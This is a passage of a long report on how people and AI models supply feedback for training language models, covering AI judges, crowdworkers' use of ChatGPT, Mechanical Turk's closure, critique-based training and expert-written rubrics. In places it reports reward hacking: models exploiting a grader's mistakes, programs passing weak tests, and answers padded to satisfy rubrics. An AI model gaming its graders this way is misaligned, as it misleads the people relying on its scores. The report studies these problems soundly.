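These were small models, and another AI model scored the results, which could favour synthetic data if the scoring and labelling models tend to rate the same answers highly. On 50 comparisons per task, the scoring model agreed with two of the researchers 66 to 78 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time on helpfulness but only 60 per cent on summaries, so the human standard was not very firm either. The $1.30 is also an estimate, based on crowdwork from 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated November 2026) puts the cost of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of AI feedback at less than one cent.

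Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists known biases of model judges, including a tendency to favor long answers and text from their own model family. Human raters can share a bias too, as the preference for confident answers showed, so how biased their data is depends on who they are and whether they have time to check the answers.

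### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer, so neither a human nor an AI model has to rate it. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs the code against a set of tests.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass every test. The passing attempts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. In a common version of the method, training makes the two successful attempts more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the six failures less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to read the programs, and the developer can repeat this for thousands of tasks, reusing each task's tests whenever the model tries it again.

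The work moves from judging answers to preparing the problems and their checks, and mistakes there can harm training. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list and every test list contains positive numbers, a program that starts its search from zero will pass but give the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. Training will reward that program as much as a correct one. Models can do some of the preparation too. Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which AI agents built whole software projects, with tests, for other models to train on.

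*AltRA-Test* (2026) explains the limits of this approach. Code either runs or doesn't, but there is no independent truth about which of two replies is better, so human judgement defines the correct label. A program can check that a letter of condolence is under 200 words, but not that it is kind. Developers try to assess some of these qualities with rubrics.

### ChatGPT and the crowdworkers

Labelling for research was an early test of whether AI could replace microtask workers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk the same instructions for classifying 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by whether a tweet was about content moderation and what position it took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of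 a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost.

The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with trained political science students, and counted only texts on which two students had agreed. The study therefore can't show how ChatGPT handles disputed texts, or whether it could do better than the students. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for two students and 56 per cent for two crowdworkers. This made ChatGPT look unusually reliable, but a second run of the same model is not an independent opinion and will tend to repeat the first run's mistakes. Still, the study is good evidence that on this kind of task a requester in 2023 could already get better labels from a chatbot than from Mechanical Turk.

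Workers could also use ChatGPT, and piece-rate pay gave them a reason to. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a detector on summaries from before ChatGPT existed and on others that ChatGPT had written, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The detector rated 21 of these (46 per cent) more likely than not to be synthetic, including 15 (33 per cent) that it rated at least 98 per cent likely.

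Keystroke records supported the result: workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the detector classed all five as human. But the sample was tiny. Allowing for the margins of error, the lower estimate could be as low as 20 per cent and the upper one as high as 61 per cent. The researchers had also chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The experiment can't show how many workers used AI for other tasks, such as drawing boxes around cars, or how many use it now.

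A larger follow-up on Prolific had similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI for the same kind of summary. In a second test with 720 other workers, the estimate was 28 per cent with no restrictions. It fell to 16 per cent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and either disabled copy and paste or showed the text as an image. Only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the most reliable signs, such as pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, admitted using AI.

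The AI summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40 per cent against 31), but they were also much more alike. That may not matter to a client who only wants a good summary, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who pays for human judgement to correct a model's habits. The data may contain another model's habits, and may cost a hundred times as much as buying that model's output directly.

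### Showing annotators a model's suggestion

Some projects openly give annotators AI output to review, so that the model does the routine work and a person keeps the final say. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement with 410 annotators. The main task was to mark themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, in quotations from New Yorkers discussing vaccines and Covid. Some annotators worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people judged each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

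The suggestions did not save time. Annotators working alone took 54 seconds per quotation, and those with suggestions took 66 to 91, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

Without help, the majority chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. The number of quotations labelled with the theme of basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a health department might conclude about its residents.

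Schroeder and colleagues then measured GPT-4 against each set of labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. It scored 0.47 against the annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because the annotators who saw the suggestions had chosen labels closer to GPT-4's, not because the model had improved.

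The experiment shows that when people approve a model's label, this is weak evidence that they would have chosen it themselves. A developer can find out what people would have chosen only by having some of them label the items before they see any suggestion. The experiment does not show whether the assisted labels were worse, because these themes have no certain right answer and the model may have pointed out some that people had missed. The annotators were also crowdworkers with no connection to the communities they were reading about, and specialists might disagree with the model more often.

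### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers and adding features to the platform on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. About four weeks later, Amazon announced in a banner on the website that the platform would close on 30 September, which gave customers 35 days to move their work elsewhere.

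According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished tasks, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. Workers had until 30 November to check their payment details, a month longer than Amazon first allowed. The workforce was also no longer available through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which companies had used to order labels and human reviews.

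Amazon said only that it had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) links the closure to AI's growing ability to do the platform's tasks, and repeats the finding that up to 46 per cent of workers were using AI. That figure is the higher of two estimates based on 46 summaries from a single task three years earlier.

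Mechanical Turk's closure has other plausible explanations. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008 and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, said it had been declining for years. Amazon had put less into improving it, and many workers had moved to competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to train models, so some of the demand had moved to other companies. Pawloski also said that when the closure was announced, some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk and some people still worked there almost full time.

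The closure alone therefore doesn't prove that AI replaced these workers. Amazon's records could help answer the question. If AI was the main cause, the number of tasks that chatbots do well, such as classifying text, should have fallen sharply after 2022, while the number of surveys, which need real people, should have fallen less. A similar fall in both would suggest that customers were leaving for other platforms. Amazon has not published these records or said how many workers were still active.

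### The work left for people

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that AI feedback of this kind still depends on a human-written constitution, which sets out the principles that a model judge applies. This gives the few people who write it a lot of influence, and Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), principles this specific carry some of the designers' own preferences. Anthropic, which still uses the method for its Claude models, has also experimented with letting groups of outsiders draw up principles together.

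Writing principles can come close to coaching when the writer sets a standard, sees how the system goes wrong and corrects it in words. Bai and colleagues noticed that a chatbot trained for too long became preachy and told users, whatever they had asked, that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and in their view the answers improved. The company's researchers did this work, while the project's crowdworkers supplied comparisons and provocative requests, as before.

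People also have to check the AI models that do the rating. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, used Google's Gemini models to score its results and tested them first. Three graduate students each labelled 50 items for each of two tasks, making 300 judgements in all. The researchers then left out one student at a time and compared how well that student and the model agreed with the other two. The model could pass even if it fell short of the student by up to 15 percentage points, and it had to pass against at least half of the students. It passed against two of the three on one task and all three on the other, which was enough to approve it for the rest of the scoring.

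*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines how the number of human reviews a developer needs depends on the AI judge. As a simplified example, suppose human scores for a chatbot's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer wants to know the average score with a standard error of 0.05. Without a model's help, people would have to review 400 answers, because 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05. If a model has already scored a very large number of answers, people only need to review enough of them to estimate its average error. If the difference between human and model scores has a standard deviation of 0.6, that takes 144 reviews, because 0.6 ÷ √144 = 0.05. A judge whose errors vary as much as the human scores would save no reviews.

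Human labels can correct training data in a similar way. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to reduce the bias in a larger AI-labelled one, and reports better results than pooling the two. Banerjee and colleagues did something close to pooling when they mixed their data, and they found no benefit.

Finally, people decide contested cases. Lambert describes research in which the best results came when people rated the hard examples and a model rated the rest. One way to find hard examples is to have the AI judge rate the same pair of answers repeatedly. Banerjee and colleagues did this 32 times per pair, and discarded the 754 of 105,882 pairs on which the helpfulness ratings split evenly. At $1.30 each, human decisions on those pairs would have cost about $980, nearly as much as the whole synthetic dataset.

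Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly shows only how much its answers vary. A judge with a consistent bias can give the same wrong answer 32 times, so people also need to review a random sample of the cases where its answers agree. For safety and mental health, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* still treats expert ratings as the standard a model has to meet.

Some cases are hard because the principles conflict or are not specific enough, a problem that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how teenagers hide drug use. A principle about helpfulness favours a full answer, but one about harm favours caution because the person asking could be a teenager. More votes from the same judge would not resolve the conflict, so a person has to decide which principle takes priority. If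 the developer adds that decision to the constitution, the judge will apply it to every similar question afterwards.

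## Written corrections and AI-assisted review, 2022–2026

Preference comparisons leave out the rater's reasons. A coach, by contrast, names what is wrong with one piece of work and then sees whether the next attempt is better. Researchers were training programs through live human reactions more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and since 2022 they have also had models that can use corrections written in ordinary language.

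### Button presses: TAMER and COACH

In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that each signal counts as 1, 0 or −1. The program learns to predict the signal each action would earn, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Because people react a moment late, it must also work out which recent action a signal refers to. In a test of a later version, *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling video game. All nine programs matched or beat their trainers' average score.

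MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's signals depend on how well the learner is currently doing. A trainer might praise a robot's first clumsy turn towards a ball and ignore the same turn ten minutes later. TAMER treats an action as deserving the same signal throughout training, so it would then lower its estimate of the turn, although nothing was wrong with it. The researchers' method, COACH, compares each action with the robot's usual behaviour at that moment, so praise means "better than usual" and silence means "about as expected". They used it to teach a small robot several behaviours.

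These trainers followed one system and soon saw whether a correction had worked, which few chatbot raters could do. But a trainer cannot use a −1 to explain that the robot turned too late.

### From a critique to a training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, replaced the button with a written comment. Their task was summarising Reddit posts, as in OpenAI's 2020 project, and the method had four steps:

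1. **Critique.** A model summarises a post. An annotator, hired through the vendor Surge AI, describes the summary's most important shortcoming in free text.
2. **Revision.** The model receives the post, its first summary and the critique, and writes five new versions.
3. **Selection.** The model then judges whether each version incorporates the critique. The researchers put this question in five different wordings and keep the version with the highest average probability of "yes".
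4. **Training.** GPT-3 learns to produce the chosen version from the post alone, without the critique.

Because of the last step, users don't have to repeat the correction. Developers can also run the cycle again on the new model's summaries, though the main results come from a single round.

The model often failed to follow the critique. Evaluators found that 57 per cent of the selected revisions addressed the critique's main point, compared with 50 per cent of revisions picked at random and 31 per cent of those written without a critique. GPT-3 therefore trained on many revisions that had missed the annotator's main complaint. An earlier version of the method, described in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), chose the revision closest in meaning to the critique. The researchers had written those critiques themselves, often describing the ideal summary. This way of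 choosing did no better than chance on the more varied critiques from paid annotators.

After training with critiques on 5,000 examples, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31 per cent of the time. The figure was 29 per cent for a version trained on the annotators' own summaries, a gap too small to establish that training with critiques worked better. Ordinary comparisons did better than either when the researchers used them to train a reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries. Critiques worked best as a supplement to comparisons, and the combination raised the figure to 51 per cent, about level with the human writers.

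The data and evaluations cost $40,000, or $8 for each training example. The money also paid for a comparison and a human-written summary of every post, so each critique alone cost less than $8.

### What a critique adds to a comparison

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a story about a quiet king that ends by calling him "Minecraft Steve". A model asked to summarise the setting answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game setting. The revised answer puts the kingdom in Minecraft and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

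Suppose a rater had instead compared the first answer with one that mentions Minecraft, is shorter and leaves out the narrator. If the rater picks the second answer, the choice does not show which of the three differences mattered.

By a rough measure from information theory, an annotator who chooses between two equally likely options provides one bit of information. Naming one of eight equally likely faults provides three bits, and suggesting a repair adds more.

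A detailed correction can also do more damage when it is wrong. If the annotator names the wrong game, the model may copy the mistake into its revision and then train on that revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately.

### Models that point out flaws

A person has to notice a fault before writing a critique of it. Saunders' team at OpenAI trained a model to suggest faults in summaries and tested whether the suggestions helped labellers find them. The labellers reviewed summaries written by a model, by people writing honestly, and by people who had deliberately included a well-hidden flaw. For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw eight suggested critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

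Labellers given suggestions found about 50 per cent more faults and took hardly any longer. They found 45 per cent of the deliberately planted flaws, compared with 27 per cent for labellers working alone. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 per cent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticism was mostly valid. Assisted labellers gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from unassisted labellers. Raters working without help had probably been rewarding answers whose faults they had missed.

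*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Because of the planted bugs, contractors knew of at least one real fault when they judged a critique.

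For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63 per cent of the time. The human reviewers made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved. They were typical of ChatGPT's trainers, and McAleese and colleagues expected that some people could outperform the model.

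CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Its longer lists of bugs were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. An invented bug wastes the reviewer's time, and if the reviewer believes it, a correct answer gets a low score. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did, but more than contractors working unaided.

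The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained on assisted reviews would write better code.

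### Whether people with AI help judge better

Newer models have since replaced those used in both OpenAI studies. As AI reviewers improve, a person with AI help has to outperform both an unaided person and the AI alone, and outperforming the AI alone has proved much harder.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The combination helped when the person was the better judge and did harm when the AI was. Most of the experiments used simple, older systems, but some newer work shows the same pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six medical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone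 but worse than the AI alone.

One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice, as *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues. Suppose a reviewer concludes from a web page that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false. An AI assistant also puts the odds at 4 to 1, based only on the same page. The odds should stay at 4 to 1, but a reviewer who treats the two judgments as independent will multiply them and get 16 to 1. If another source then favors the claim being false by 6 to 1, the correct odds are 4 to 6, so the claim is probably false. The reviewer instead gets 16 to 6 and accepts it. When reviewers make this mistake, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

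In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a claim. The AI assistant alone did better than unaided people on every legal requirement, but people using it generally did better still. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, shows in more detail when people can improve on AI checking. Paid raters from Prolific and an AI system checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time and the AI 87.7 per cent. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. Where confidence was 62 per cent or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the raters' majority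 vote.

This left people only 280 sentences to judge, about 15 per cent of the total. On those, their majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the majority vote for these sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent and showed no sign of harming it where the AI was wrong. In a follow-up that used majority votes, this kind of help brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the follow-up was open to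 people who had taken part before.

With practice, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent by the final round. The evidence display no longer helped, and raters did worse with the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence than with no help. A vendor could therefore worsen its best raters' work by giving them a tool that had helped them as beginners.

Experts can also follow AI suggestions too closely. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI help did not improve their average accuracy. When using AI to check the work, one specialist missed fewer awakenings than any colleague but added many false ones. In another phase, this person looked only at the moments the AI had highlighted.

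Evidence on AI debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while weaker AI judges had no comparable gain in most settings. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate on their difficult sentences and found no benefit.

AI reviewers working alone also have serious weaknesses. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts could depend on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific, conventional-looking methods even when those methods contained the flaw. Developers could not safely leave review to the models alone, although people might have missed the same flaws.

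### Written feedback and newer models

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether critiques still help when a developer already has a score for every answer. A small model attempted a task, a much larger one criticised the attempt, and the small model tried again. Simply rewarding both attempts taught the small model to use critiques but barely improved its first answers, which are what most users see.

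Two other methods did improve them. One trained the model to give its revised answer at the first attempt, and the other trained it to predict the critique. The results below are for first attempts without any critique:

| Task | Scores only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
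| MATH500, competition problems | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. The revision method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct.

Copying only the successful revisions, as in Scheurer and colleagues' method, also did worse, because the model learned nothing from failed ones. Song and colleagues instead compared each revision with the average first attempt, so the model learned from failed revisions too.

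Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked how much expert time written feedback could save on work that a program can't check. One model wrote short stories, and another, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, planned AI safety experiments. An expert assessed samples of their work in writing. A weaker grader learned to imitate these assessments and supplied the rewards for training. When the models began to exploit the grader's mistakes, the expert could correct the grader by assessing the models' latest work.

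For the experiment plans, this method achieved the full benefit of having the expert grade everything, with a tenth as many expert assessments. For the stories, it needed a third as many for the full benefit and a twentieth for about 80 per cent of it. A grader trained only on the expert's scores was much easier to exploit. One trained only on the written comments did as well as one trained on both. Adding the expert's advice to the grader's instructions, without retraining the grader, recovered only about a third of the possible gain.

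The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, and Ye and Benton tested only two tasks. Human experts might be less consistent and would be slower. The smaller successful run for the experiment plans began with 3,000 assessments. If each took a person 50 minutes, as the code reviews at OpenAI did, the first batch alone would take 2,500 hours.

People wrote the feedback used in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chip company Nvidia. The project used their comments and edits to train one model to write similar criticism of drafts and another to revise the drafts. Together, the two models improved answers to open-ended questions.

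### Fewer judgements, each harder to check

Jain and colleagues' figures suggest roughly how this could affect raters' hours. If a developer wanted five ratings per sentence, people would need about 381 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences at the first experiment's pace of 25.2 ratings an hour. Rating only the 280 difficult sentences would take about 95 hours at the pace of the follow-up with evidence, 14.8 ratings an hour. The number of ratings would fall by 85 per cent and the hours by 75 per cent. A developer might use the saved hours to check more sentences, but the human work per sentence would still be far lower.

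The remaining work would require more skill. OpenAI's code reviewers had years of experience but still lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Margondai and colleagues point to the old problem that automation leaves people the hardest cases and takes away the routine work that kept up their skills.

It would also be harder to tell who was doing the work well. Two reviewers can name different real faults in the same answer, so disagreement does not mean either was careless. Agreement can also be misleading if both accepted the same AI suggestion. Planted flaws can serve as gold questions, but at 50 minutes a review, a test of 20 reviews with one flaw each takes nearly 17 hours. A reviewer who finds nine of the 20 flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Planted bugs also differ from natural ones, and in the CriticGPT study the planted ones were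 harder to find.

Writing critiques meets the first condition for a coaching role, because the person explains the error. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators also decided which fault mattered most, but they had no authority over the model, and most of the work covered only one round. Repeated assessments like those in Ye and Benton's experiment would let a person follow one system over time.

Demand for people to do this is much less certain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using methods such as debate to supervise its models in production, though companies may not publish all their methods. Models also wrote the critiques in both 2026 training experiments. Neither experiment compared these with critiques from human experts, so it is unknown how much a developer would gain by paying people to write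 critiques.

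## Professionals hired to teach models, 2024–2026

Developers have bought written judgements on a large scale in the form of rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. A model can use one rubric to grade thousands of attempts at the same task, whereas a critique applies to a single piece of work. An hour of an expert's time spent on a rubric therefore produces feedback on many more answers, which helps to explain why developers pay lawyers and doctors higher rates than workers were ever offered on Mechanical Turk.

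Much of the best evidence on this work comes from Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), the English original of the article about Katya. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

### Why developers needed professionals

Around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that progress was levelling off. Dzieza reports that training on raters' preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where code could be tested automatically.

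Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that little other work has a test of this kind. The company matched 29 public AI benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. They covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It also left out benchmarks that models have already largely solved, so some of the gaps may be work that AI does well.

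Even where tests exist, models can fail most of them. Mercor and the legal software company Harvey had lawyers build a benchmark of 1,749 tasks in 24 areas of law, graded on finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. The highest score listed in late 2026 was 27.4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer that wants a better score needs someone to specify what the failed documents lacked. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune (2025) that the opportunity lay in teaching models "judgment, nuance, and taste".

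Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, two years after three 19-year-olds founded it. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as its rivals, and Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, has also entered the business. The vendors advertise very large pools of workers. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but this figure probably counts everyone who has signed up, as the old Mechanical Turk figure did, and is little guide to how many have work.

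There are far fewer buyers. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen AI companies want this data in bulk, and vendors compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) confirms from financial documents that Mercor depends heavily on the companies that build the main models. Appen and Sama had the same weakness when they lost Google and Meta as customers.

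### How to write a rubric

The details vary between projects, but the work usually goes as follows:

1. A professional writes a prompt, a request of the sort that comes up in their job. Some developers want only prompts that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers".
2. The professional writes the ideal answer, or "golden output". On some projects they also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step they took in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.
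3. They break the answer down into criteria that somebody else could check. "Gives sound advice" is too vague, but "states that notice must arrive by 14 March" is not.
4. Each criterion gets a number of points according to its importance.
5. A second worker reviews the rubric and may send it back.
6. During training, a model acting as judge grades new answers against the criteria. The total becomes the reward.

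Finding a question the model gets wrong can be the slowest part of the work, because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve an advanced physics problem and then give directions that require changing between train lines that don't connect.

Mercor also creates the files and emails that AI agents need to work with. A team of consultants or lawyers plays the staff of an imaginary firm, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres, and produces a hundred or more documents. The company calls this world-building, and one worker described doing it for several 16-hour days. A second team then uses the documents to devise tasks that an agent fails, and writes rubrics for them. Nobody told workers how large the operation was, but they saw team names such as "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests it was very large.

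In a related job, mathematicians correct the model as it works. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (2026), circe, a pseudonymous engineer at an AI company, describes how a friend called R did this for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary. R set a problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to solve it step by step. R marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from there. It typically took up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

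### A worked example

Suppose a café owner wants to leave a five-year lease after three years. The lease allows this if the owner gives written notice, and the deadline is nine days away. It also says that the notice has no effect if any rent is overdue, and the owner is a month behind. A lawyer writes this up as a request for advice, with three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that notice must be given within nine days | 5 |
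| States that the owner must first pay the overdue rent | 3 |
| Uses plain language and fits on one page | 2 |

If a model's answer meets only the first and third criteria, the judge awards 7 points out of 10 and the reward is 0.7. An answer that meets only the second and third gets a reward of 0.5.

The difference between the two scores is useful for training the model, but neither answer would get the café owner out of the lease. An owner who followed the first answer would send a notice that has no effect, and one who followed the second would pay the rent but miss the deadline. The scoring awards points for each condition separately, although the lease requires both. The lawyer could fix this by combining the conditions into a single criterion worth 8 points, but the judge would then score an answer that found one condition the same as an answer that found neither.

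A rubric can also reward an answer for covering everything. A memo that lists 25 possible problems with the lease will probably mention the deadline and the rent, but the owner won't know which of the 25 matter. The lawyer can deduct points for irrelevant warnings, but a model can then learn to pad the answer in some other way. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares rubric writing to designing the bar exam for lawyers. The comparison applies here too, because people can learn to pass an exam without learning to do the job.

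### Moving the weight to neglected criteria

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem that develops during training. Models learn to meet easy criteria, such as fluency and format, quickly but difficult ones much more slowly. If the weights on these criteria never change, small differences in polish can still determine which answer scores highest, even when that answer misses the main point of the request.

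The researchers' remedy recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each request, the model writes eight answers, and a judge compares them in pairs and scores every criterion from 0 to 10. The method then estimates how well the group already does on each criterion, counting the best-rewarded answers most, and adjusts the weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − share of the maximum score already achieved)²

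A final step scales the new weights so that they add up to the old total.

In the café example, suppose the judge gives a polished memo 4 for the deadline and 10 for each of the other two criteria, and gives a rougher memo 7 for the deadline and 6 for each of the others. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the polished memo wins by 7.0 to 6.5. If the group's answers achieve half the maximum on the deadline and 80 per cent on the other criteria, the weights change to about 8.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and the rougher memo wins by 6.9 to 4.8.

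The rent condition has little weight for now, although the café owner's notice depends on it. Its weight would rise again if later answers started to neglect it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three models and six benchmarks. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one of the method's two versions beat the best alternative. The average gain for each model was between 1.4 and 2.5 points out of 100, which is modest compared with the benefit of using rubrics at all. Training with fixed weights had already raised the largest model's average from 54.4 to 66.4, and the new method raised it to 68.9.

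They also tried a stricter approach, in which an answer that broke a hard rule could not make up for it with other qualities. This did worse than fixed weights for all three models. One possible reason is that, as with the 8-point criterion, it is hard to tell answers apart when most of them fail.

Results were similar in experiments where GPT-4o chose the starting weights for the criteria and in experiments where every criterion counted equally. The researchers did not test whether experts would choose better weights than GPT-4o, but the finding suggests that professionals contribute mainly by identifying the right criteria, since reweighting cannot restore a criterion they left out.

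### Advertised pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Built In found higher offers at Surge AI. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, a rate Foody discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Two Mercor advertisements, *Consulting Expert* and *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, show its pay for more ordinary work.

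| Work | Advertised rate per hour | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital partners, start-up chief executives | $500–$1,000 | Surge AI |
| Management consultants, investment bankers | $300–$500 | Surge AI |
| Medical fellows | $250–$450 | Surge AI |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | Various |
| Condensed-matter physicists | Up to $170 | Various |
| Poets | $150 | Mercor |
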